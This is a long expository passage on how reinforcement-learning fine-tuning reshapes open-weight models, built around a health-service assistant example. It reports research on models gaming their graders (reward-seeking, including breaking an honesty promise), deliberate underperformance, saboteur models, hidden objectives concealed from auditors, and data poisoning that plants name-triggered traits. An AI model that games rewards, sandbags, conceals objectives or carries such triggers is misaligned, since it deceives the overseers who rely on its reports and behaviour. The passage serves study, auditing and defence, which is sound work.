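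Suppose the downloaded model leaves the decision entirely to the man with the broken hip in 95 per cent of its answers (A) and offers to bring in his daughter in 5 per cent (B). The odds are 19 to 1 against B, and the natural log of 19 is 2.94. B's reward must therefore exceed A's by 2.94β for the two answers to become equally likely, and by 5.89β for the odds to become 19 to 1 in favour of B.

Under the points scheme described earlier, answer B scores 2 points more than answer A. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer B. The last column is for a model that almost never gave B before training.

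| β | B starts at 5 per cent | B starts at 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 0.68 | 50% | 1.9% |
| 0.34 | 95% | 26% |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every point value has the same effect as halving β. The service sets both the point values and β, and in principle it can overcome any inherited leaning that its reward covers.

Under the formula, two answers that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the upstream developer's model. A reward for accuracy and family involvement would therefore leave an inherited habit of deferring to doctors as common as before, unless the habit correlated with either of them. Real training only approximates this result, because all answers depend on the same weights and training stops before it reaches the optimum.

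### What dropping the penalty changes

When β is zero, the best possible model gives only top-scoring answers, however rare they were before training. If several answers tie for the top score, the starting model and incidental details of training still determine which of them the model gives.

Dropping the penalty doesn't help with answers the model never writes, because the scorer never receives them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

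Suppose the service samples a group of 16 answers to each of 2,000 questions. If the assistant offers to involve relatives in 5 per cent of its answers, about 1,120 of the 2,000 groups will contain at least one such offer on the first pass. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, about 32 groups will. If it is one in a million, the whole pass has about a 3 per cent chance of containing any such offer.

The simplest remedy is to train on the 2,000 local examples first. If that raises the share of desired answers from 0.1 to 20 per cent, almost every group will contain at least one that the scorer can reward. Another remedy is to give partial credit, for example for asking who will be at home. Such partial answers are more common, and rewarding them can make the model more likely to produce the full answer.

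Training without a penalty doesn't necessarily take a model far from its starting point. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), a theoretical study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), proves that a run can in principle move a model's language arbitrarily far from the base model's while still maximising reward. But it also cites an earlier proposal, RL's Razor, that reinforcement learning tends to find the high-reward solution closest to the base model. The paper suggests that large drift occurs mainly when a task requires behaviour the model doesn't already have. Offering to call a relative is well within an assistant's existing behaviour, so the service's developers should expect training to change the model only slightly and leave much of its inherited behaviour in place.

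### When random rewards raise scores

Some models improve on a test even when the reward has nothing to do with the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
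|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| A final answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers or using a coin toss almost never helped Llama and OLMo 2 models, and some of them got worse. The two OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward depended on the correct answer.

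Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a pattern learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it had no means of running the code. It solved 61 per cent of the problems when it wrote code and 28 per cent when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Across the rewards, 58 per cent of the model's improvement came from problems on which it switched from prose to code. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, but doing so lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant by 21.6 points.

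According to Shao and colleagues, random rewards can strengthen one habit in particular because of clipping, a limit on how far one round of training can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should push every habit up and down equally, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If the limit is 20 per cent of the current probability, a token at 2 per cent can rise only to 2.4 per cent, while clipping never restricts the rise of a token at 90 per cent, because its ceiling would be 108 per cent. Common habits therefore have more room to grow than rare ones. When the researchers turned clipping off, the improvement no longer appeared reliably, and performance rose or fell by chance in separate runs.

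Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that random rewards prompt the model to retrieve stored answers. The original results partly support this view. On a 2025 competition written after the models' training data ended, the rewards unrelated to correctness changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

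A third explanation is that bad rewards harm strong models less. *Checking the Checkers* reports evidence that the clipping effect is too small to guide learning and that random rewards can also improve models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's choices are.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Those extra tokens were about 0.1 per cent of what the model had already been trained on. Both versions then learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The quality of the answers can't explain the difference, so some of the effect must depend on the model being trained.

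The debate is still open, but on every account the gain comes from something the model already had. So a higher score after training doesn't show that the health service's assistant learned from the local reward. The service could train a second copy with the same rewards shuffled at random among the answers. If that copy starts involving relatives just as often, the local reward isn't responsible for the change. The starting prompt also needs checking, because *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training.

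Starting models also differ in how well they tolerate a partly wrong reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common mistake. With up to 30 per cent of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a clean reward. At 50 per cent and above, Llama got worse on mathematics and science, while Qwen models still improved with up to 70 per cent wrong. Because Llama was learning the wrong answers, its reward during mathematics training looked almost the same however many there were, and a local developer who watched only the reward curve wouldn't notice the decline.

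### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects them

The results with random rewards are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues make the best-known case that it doesn't. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than their base models when k was small, but lower when k was large.

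For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

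Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could introduce new reasoning patterns. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found that training raised scores on two scheduling and sequence problems, but often by reinforcing superficial shortcuts.

The best counterexample is Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which NVIDIA trained for much longer than usual and on less familiar tasks. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded every time, while the base model never succeeded however many attempts it had. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly finds, in small, controlled experiments, that a reward that gives sufficiently frequent and accurate feedback throughout a task can teach behaviour that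 the base model had almost no chance of producing. In the same experiments, random rewards on a broad range of prompts severely damaged the model's abilities.

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Training mostly selects from what the model can already do when the run is fairly short and only a complete correct answer earns a reward, but it can build new behaviour in steps when there is partial credit and enough time. The claim that reinforcement learning can never add an ability now looks wrong, but a developer with a small budget will probably get mostly selection.

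Reinforcement learning selects among responses the model can already produce, which is enough for part of what the health service wants. Its assistant can already write a sentence offering to call someone's daughter, and only needs to do so more often and in the right cases. But it can't learn the telephone number of the district's volunteer visitors from a reward, because it would have to produce the number by chance before the scorer could reward it. A ministry working in a language that the model barely writes has the same problem on a larger scale. Both need examples or reference documents to supply what the model lacks.

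### How far rewards move a model's values

The experiments above mostly used problems with checkable answers. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked the balance between honesty and kindness, which is closer to the health service's concern. They trained two assistants, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on two preference datasets with two methods, DPO and PPO, giving eight combinations. Each model had one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then one pass of preference training.

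At regular points in that second pass, the researchers gave the models short scenes. In one, someone asks how a cake tasted, and the model knows how many stars out of five the speaker would give it. The model chooses among eight replies, four descriptions and their negations, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula from research on human politeness, in which the value of a reply is

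U = w₁·(information) + w₂·(kindness) + w₃·(appearance)

Information is how well the listener could work out the true rating, and kindness is how good the rating would seem. Appearance is how well the reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The fitted weights show which of these best explain a model's choices.

The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. As one might expect, UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight on information, and HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, increased the weight on kindness. But with both datasets and both methods, Qwen kept a higher weight on information and a lower weight on appearance than Llama.

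The one exception was PPO, which brought all four of its models to about the same projected balance between honesty and kindness, while DPO left Qwen leaning much further towards honesty than Llama. A shared reward can therefore sometimes erase a difference between starting models. The study is limited as evidence about pretraining because both starting models had already been trained as assistants, so the lasting differences could come from that earlier post-training. A longer run might also have reduced them.

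Reinforcement learning can also change several values at once. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic conversations about health, science, education and other subjects. Compared with models that had the same amount of other training, the rewarded models did better on over 80 per cent of more than 50 separate tests, and the improvement persisted when users tried to provoke bad behaviour.

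Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, without access to OpenAI's data. They trained a rank-32 adapter for 100 steps, with 32 prompts a step and 16 answers to each prompt, or 51,200 answers in all. The effects were much weaker on other models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The researchers suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for these models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

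This shows that outsiders can change broad behaviour in some open-weight models with a modest training run, which is encouraging for local developers. However, upstream developers already train for truthfulness and caution. The starting model may lean against shared decisions, and the KL formula predicts that the same reward would then have less effect.

### Reward shaping

Developers often add terms to a reward to guide training, such as a small penalty for each token or a bonus for using the right format. This is called reward shaping. It can speed up training, but it can also change which behaviour scores best.

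In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It earned a bonus for progress towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which terms can be added to a reward without ever changing which behaviour is best. Their rule assigns a value Φ to every situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) at each step, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Any other kind of term can change the best behaviour in some task, so a developer can't rely on it without knowing more about the task.

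For a language model, the situation is the question plus the text written so far. With no discount, the added terms over a whole answer are (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_end − Φ_last), which simplifies to Φ_end − Φ₀. If every finished answer has Φ_end = 0, the total is −Φ₀ for all answers to that question, so the best answer stays the same. This also holds with a KL penalty, because adding the same amount to every reward multiplies every p·exp(r/β) by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels that factor.

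The health service could use this to give temporary credit. An answer might gain one point when it covers the medical facts and another when it asks about help at home, then lose both at the end. The temporary points let the training program credit the sentences that made progress, while the final score still depends only on the local reward.

Length and format terms usually don't have this form, because developers want them to change the answers, but they can also have unintended effects. Suppose the service subtracts 0.01 points per token to keep answers short, and the offer to call the daughter takes 60 tokens. The offer's lead falls from 2 points to 1.4. With β at 0.34, the assistant would make the offer 76 per cent of the time instead of 95. If the offer took 200 tokens, the penalty would cancel its lead.

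A simple reward term can quickly dominate a model's behaviour. When Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer containing the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 99 per cent of its answers within 20 steps. When they combined the reward for boxed answers with a ban on Python, the Qwen model no longer improved, but an OLMo 2 model that wrote code badly gained 8.9 points, having got worse without the ban. A shaping term that improves one starting model may therefore make another worse.

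The upstream developer's own shaping can also carry over into local training. If upstream training used reward u with penalty weight β₁, and local training then uses reward r with weight β₂, applying the formula twice makes each answer's final probability proportional to

p₀·exp(u/β₁ + r/β₂)

where p₀ is the probability before either stage. The local reward is added to the upstream one and doesn't replace it. An upstream charge for length that made longer answers eleven times less likely would still count against them, and a local reward would need a lead of 2.4β₂ just to cancel it.

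The experimental evidence on this is indirect. In the study by Glass and colleagues described earlier, models edited to give short answers still did so after reinforcement learning on other prompts, but that behaviour came from a direct edit to the weights, not from a length reward. The lasting difference between Qwen and Llama in Murthy and colleagues' results is consistent with the effects of upstream rewards persisting through local training, but it could come from any earlier stage of training. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would train one copy of a model with a length term in the upstream reward and one without, then give both the same local training. Olmo 3 would suit such a test because it is fully open.

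### Models that have learned to seek reward

Upstream reinforcement learning may also teach a model something more general than a preference for short answers. A model trained on many scored tasks may learn to work out what the grader (whatever process scores its answers) rewards, and to provide that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that shares the developer's aim.

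To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents about its grader. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. A model that doesn't care about the grader should follow the leadership's preference in both cases. The researchers put this information in training documents rather than the prompt because a model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test.

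They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run that focused on abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor it would be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in the run broke it 87 per cent of the time if its documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

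The trend also appeared in harmless choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. Both the level of reward-seeking and its increase varied from test to test.

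Developers can't download these versions of o3, but they can download gpt-oss-120b. Højmark and colleagues found that the two sets of documents shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. After further training that rewarded cheating on tests, the shift was 86 points. A local developer who starts from this model may therefore inherit some reward-seeking, and could increase it by training the model with a reward that is easy to cheat.

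Varied training may encourage reward-seeking. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets stronger only when that task comes up, whereas working out what the grader will reward can help with all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments like this one.

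The danger for the health service is that the assistant learns what the scorer rewards without adopting the service's aim. It would offer to call the daughter, or respect a patient's wish to decide alone, whenever the scorer rewarded this, so it could get full marks throughout training. If the hospital later wrote in the hidden instructions that managers were grading the assistant on how quickly patients leave, a reward-seeking assistant might press the man with the broken hip to go straight home, whether or not his daughter could look after him.

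More training with the same reward may not correct this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader earns a high reward, so training does not penalise it. Adding more kinds of patient question might not help either, because the model could predict the right answer to those too.

The tendency doesn't always appear. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. But the comparison was possible only because the Allen Institute had published both versions. With most open-weight models, a local developer can test the finished assistant for reward-seeking but can't find out whether the original developer's reinforcement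 learning caused it.

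## Checking whether the earlier objective is gone

After the local training, the health service's assistant offers to call the daughter of the man with the broken hip. But the service still has to find out whether the old leaning towards individual decisions is gone, or has only stopped appearing in the kinds of case the training covered. Developers faced the same problem in 2025, when one company retrained DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to remove its political censorship. Outside researchers tested the result.

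### The filter and the weights

A company that offers a model over the internet can add a filter, which is separate software that blocks certain questions or answers. The filter is not included when someone downloads the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that developers' own websites blocked many prompts that the same models answered when run locally. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 politically sensitive prompts when run locally, but was much stricter on its official website.

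R1 was different because its weights also produced censorship. It normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on sensitive questions about China it usually skipped the reasoning and either gave a stock statement of the Chinese government's position or refused to answer. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

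Downloading R1 therefore removes the filter but not this behaviour. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate layer to delete. A local developer has to train the behaviour away and then check that it is gone.

### How the researchers measured the censorship

A test for political censorship has to leave out questions that any cautious model would refuse. Naseh and colleagues found an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 per cent of them, largely because many asked for something harmful.

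They therefore built their own set. They defined 96 categories of sensitive subject from an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, then collected questions on these subjects from Twitter and Reddit and had GPT-4o write 1,164 more. After dropping any prompt that at least one of three other models treated as unsafe, they kept only the prompts that R1 censored, which left 10,030.

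The researchers selected these English prompts because R1 censored them, so its censorship rate on them is 100 per cent. A second set of 30 new questions in each category gives a better estimate, because the researchers did not select those by R1's response. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90 per cent of questions in 86 of them. The lowest rate was 67 per cent, for questions about the Great Leap Forward.

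The rate also depended on the language. When Naseh and colleagues translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent in Chinese, 81.3 per cent in Korean and 61.2 per cent in Farsi. The type of task mattered even more. They saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate the archived articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. A tester who asked R1 only for summaries would have concluded that it had no political restrictions.

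### Six smaller models

DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1 with about 800,000 examples. Four are built on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama. They censored their answers to between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of the 10,030 prompts, or about 15 to 30 prompts each, mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Despite these low rates, distillation can pass on censorship very easily, as Naseh and colleagues showed. They added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 censored answers in the mixture, the model censored its answers to 95.5 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 10, it censored 82 per cent, or 98.5 per cent when all 10 used the same refusal. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, while scores on mathematics and science tests stayed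 largely the same.

DeepSeek's distilled models probably lack most of the censorship because their training examples contained very little of it. If the health service uses a large model to write its 2,000 examples, a few dozen answers that treat the decision as the patient's alone could be enough to teach that stance, and ordinary test scores wouldn't show it.

### Perplexity's retrained version

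The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 and released the result as R1 1776. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity reported that the new model answered without political censorship and reasoned about as well as the original. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 on all 10,030 of their prompts through Perplexity's service, and the model censored none.

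They were less impressed by the accuracy of the answers. For 600 of the prompts, they compared R1 1776's answers with those of the original R1, obtained using a prompting technique that got past most of the censorship. GPT-4.1 judged the original model's answer more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false.

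This is only moderate evidence that the retraining harmed accuracy, because both judges were language models and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's method with their own. But a model can stop refusing without learning to answer well, so a test that counts only refusals is incomplete. The health service's assistant might likewise learn to suggest local help but name a visiting service that doesn't exist.

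### The compressed copy

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which Perplexity had made from DeepSeek's largest distilled Llama model. They used a program that gets a model to name subjects it avoids, rather than a fixed list of questions. The program then has the model write six requests about each subject and tries them. If at least half fail, it counts the subject as refused and uses it to look for others.

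The researchers tested the program on Tulu 3, an open model whose refusal training data is public. It found 83 per cent of the 36 topics in that data, compared with 77 per cent when they just asked the model what it wouldn't discuss. The difference was greater for DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, where the program found the politically sensitive subjects that asking had missed.

At its original precision, R1 1776 refused none of the politically sensitive topic groups. A compressed copy, which stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, refused ten of them. Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model during development, but its live service was running the compressed copy. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

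Rounding probably explains the difference, although Rager and colleagues did not establish the cause. Suppose 8-bit storage divides the range from −0.5 to 0.5 into steps of about 0.004. If retraining moved a weight from 0.099 to 0.100, both values would round to the same stored number, so the change would be lost. If the same small change carried another weight across a rounding boundary, its stored value would move a whole step, four times as far as retraining moved the weight. Compression could therefore badly damage a behaviour that depends on many small changes while leaving the model's general abilities almost intact.

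The two groups also got different results for DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model. Naseh and colleagues found censorship on only 0.15 per cent of their prompts, while Rager and colleagues found refusals across a wide range of political subjects. Their methods probably explain much of the difference. Naseh and colleagues used questions that the full-sized R1 had censored, whereas Rager and colleagues searched for subjects that the smaller model avoided. A fixed list of questions is good for comparing two versions of a model, but the service also needs a search like Rager and colleagues' to find behaviour that its list misses.

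### Effects outside the subject of the retraining

These tests all covered political subjects, so they could not detect an effect on unrelated work. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported such an effect in the open-weight R1. When a request for code included an irrelevant mention of something politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, the code was up to 50 per cent more likely to contain severe security flaws.

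A developer who had removed every political refusal would have had no reason to look for this effect. The equivalent for the health service would be an assistant that gives worse advice about blood thinners when a patient mentions living alone. The service can test for such effects by asking pairs of questions that differ only in that detail and having clinicians check the medical facts in both answers.

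### Traits that pass between related models

Training examples can also carry a trait that nobody can see in them. Cloud and colleagues introduced the term "subliminal learning" in a 2025 experiment in which they told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the model on the lists. The second copy then often named that animal as its favourite. The effect appeared only when both models had the same starting weights. The earlier experiments with preference labels showed that a judge model can pass on a preference in a similar way.

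Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this transfer is fragile. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, it peaked at a certain adapter rank, which differed between animals, and disappeared with full retraining. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

The learned preference also depended heavily on the hidden instructions. In one test, researchers trained a rank-8 adapter on numbers from a model that favoured wolves, using a hidden instruction that identified the model being trained as ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, 97.9 per cent of its answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. The rate was 13 per cent with an empty instruction and 0.9 per cent with one that identified it as Qwen, compared with 8.9 per cent for the original model.

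This fragility is reassuring for people using a model, because the trait often fails to appear, but it also makes the trait harder to detect in testing. The health service's planned test with the hidden instructions removed could miss an inherited trait that appears only under the instructions used in training, so the service needs to test with and without them.

### Poisoned data that needs clean data

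Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that training data that is harmless alone can be harmful in a mixture. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only lists of numbers, so the resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. When they trained a copy of the model on these examples, it never answered in German.

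They then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the 5,000 examples alone for the same number of steps had no such effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30 per cent of them came from the German-speaking model, and it disappeared when all of them did.

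The researchers explain this with a simple regression model. In the first 5,000 examples, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can attach the hidden trait to either. Training mostly attaches it to the task, which makes up much more of the text than the name, so the trait doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The added examples contain the same task without the trait, so only the name can explain the trait.

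In their formula, the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the name is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂)]

Here n₁ is the number of poisoned examples, n₂ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure the model's resistance to attaching the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76 per cent. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3 per cent.

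The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. It doesn't explain why 50,000 poisoned examples were enough to teach the trait to a small Gemma model without any clean data. In another experiment, unrelated instruction data did have some effect.

The phenomenon also occurs without hidden signals between copies of a model. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which "Michael" asks for the name of a bird and receives an obsolete name from a nineteenth-century book. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use today raised the share of answers to Michael in a nineteenth-century style from 8.1 to 71.9 per cent, even on general questions. In a third experiment, the data showed an assistant cheating on small tasks under an instruction to cheat. Mixing in honest answers raised the rate of broadly harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent,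 while the rate under a normal instruction stayed at about 4.5 per cent.

These models were small and mostly trained with adapters, and the researchers poisoned the data on purpose. But a hospital could create similar conditions by accident. Suppose it buys 600 example answers from a rehabilitation company, written by a model that tends to recommend admitting patients to a ward. Each question has the company's standard heading. The hospital trains a trial copy on the 600 answers, sees no change and approves them. It then trains its assistant on those answers mixed with 2,000 of its own examples, which have no heading. The assistant could learn to favour admission whenever the heading appears.

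Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before combining data from different sources, though they haven't tested this. After training the assistant on the full mixture, the hospital can also test it with and without each source's heading.

### What access to the weights adds

Researchers have tested how much access to the weights helps by hiding an objective in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first of these tests, called auditing games, in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, if a reward model gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the model adds chocolate even when it doesn't suit the dish.

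*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an exercise in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data, and notes that the team without the data failed. That team also lacked the weights and could only interact with the model through text, so the exercise can't show how much each kind of access contributed.

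Anthropic's later paper, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, describes an AI investigator that played the same game. It found the objective in 13 per cent of runs, and its success rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers pooled findings from many runs. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were both key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

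Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public replica of the model from Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to conceal its objective, prompts almost never got it to reveal the objective. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature became active whenever the model exploited a reward-model flaw, and when it processed the training documents that described those flaws.

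However, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so someone without the training documents might not have recognised its meaning. Developers can learn from the weights that several odd habits share a cause, but they often need the training data to identify it.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that have 14 hidden behaviours between them. An AI investigator tried to identify these behaviours through ordinary conversation, and then with one additional tool at a time.

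| What the investigator could use | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | Any | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes passages for the model to continue outside the chat format | Control of the exact input text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that gets the model to write the user's side | Control of the exact input text | 53.2% |
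| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes the first words of the answer | Control of the exact input text | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting internal activity towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't examine the weights. Tools that did examine them helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had been trained less strongly to conceal it. For these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When models had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly to conceal their behaviour, no tool of any kind beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

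Open weights still have an advantage here, because anyone who runs a model controls exactly what text goes into it, including the start of the model's answer. Rager and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic let customers write the start of an answer, but most popular services, including OpenAI's and Google's, did not. A local developer can also compare a model's internal activity before and after training. AuditBench cites a study in which this comparison identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than prompting did.

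Training a model can be more useful than inspecting it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team at the UK's AI Security Institute five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The team classified one of the five correctly using prompts and the models' internal activity, and two when it could also train the models. But training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. The same training also improved some honest models, so it worked better as a remedy than as a test.

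The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers don't always have the access needed for such training, and that the training may not be feasible for open-ended tasks where nobody can easily demonstrate a perfect answer. A health service with open weights has the access, but many of its questions are open-ended. It could use this method to check whether the assistant is withholding knowledge about medicines, but not to prove that the assistant has the right attitude to families.

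People also remain important in these investigations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had an Anthropic researcher and an AI investigator examine three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. Together they classified all five correctly, but the AI investigator alone identified only one saboteur. The researcher found the evidence against the other two by reading individual conversations, because averages over thousands of conversations had hidden it. These models weren't trying to hide, so the result is weak evidence about models that are.

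The health service can search its own training data for headings, repeated phrases and answers from other models, but it usually can't search the data used to train the original model. If it finds a strange habit in the model that its own examples don't explain, it may be able to train the habit away without learning where it came from.

### Why value questionnaires mislead

A value questionnaire may not reliably show whether the old leaning has gone. The service could ask the assistant before and after training how strongly it agrees that families should take part in medical decisions, and compare the scores. But in 2025, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that survey-based tests of models' cultural values were unreliable. The apparent values changed with the format of the questions. A model that matched a culture's views on some issues did not necessarily match them on others, and telling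 a model to answer from a particular culture's perspective gave erratic results.

A questionnaire's format can make a model appear to hold a value it does not hold. Suppose a question asks who should decide about treatment, with "the patient alone" as option A and "the patient together with the family" as option B. If a model picks A 70 per cent of the time regardless of content, it appears to favour individual decisions. Swapping the options makes the same model appear to favour families.

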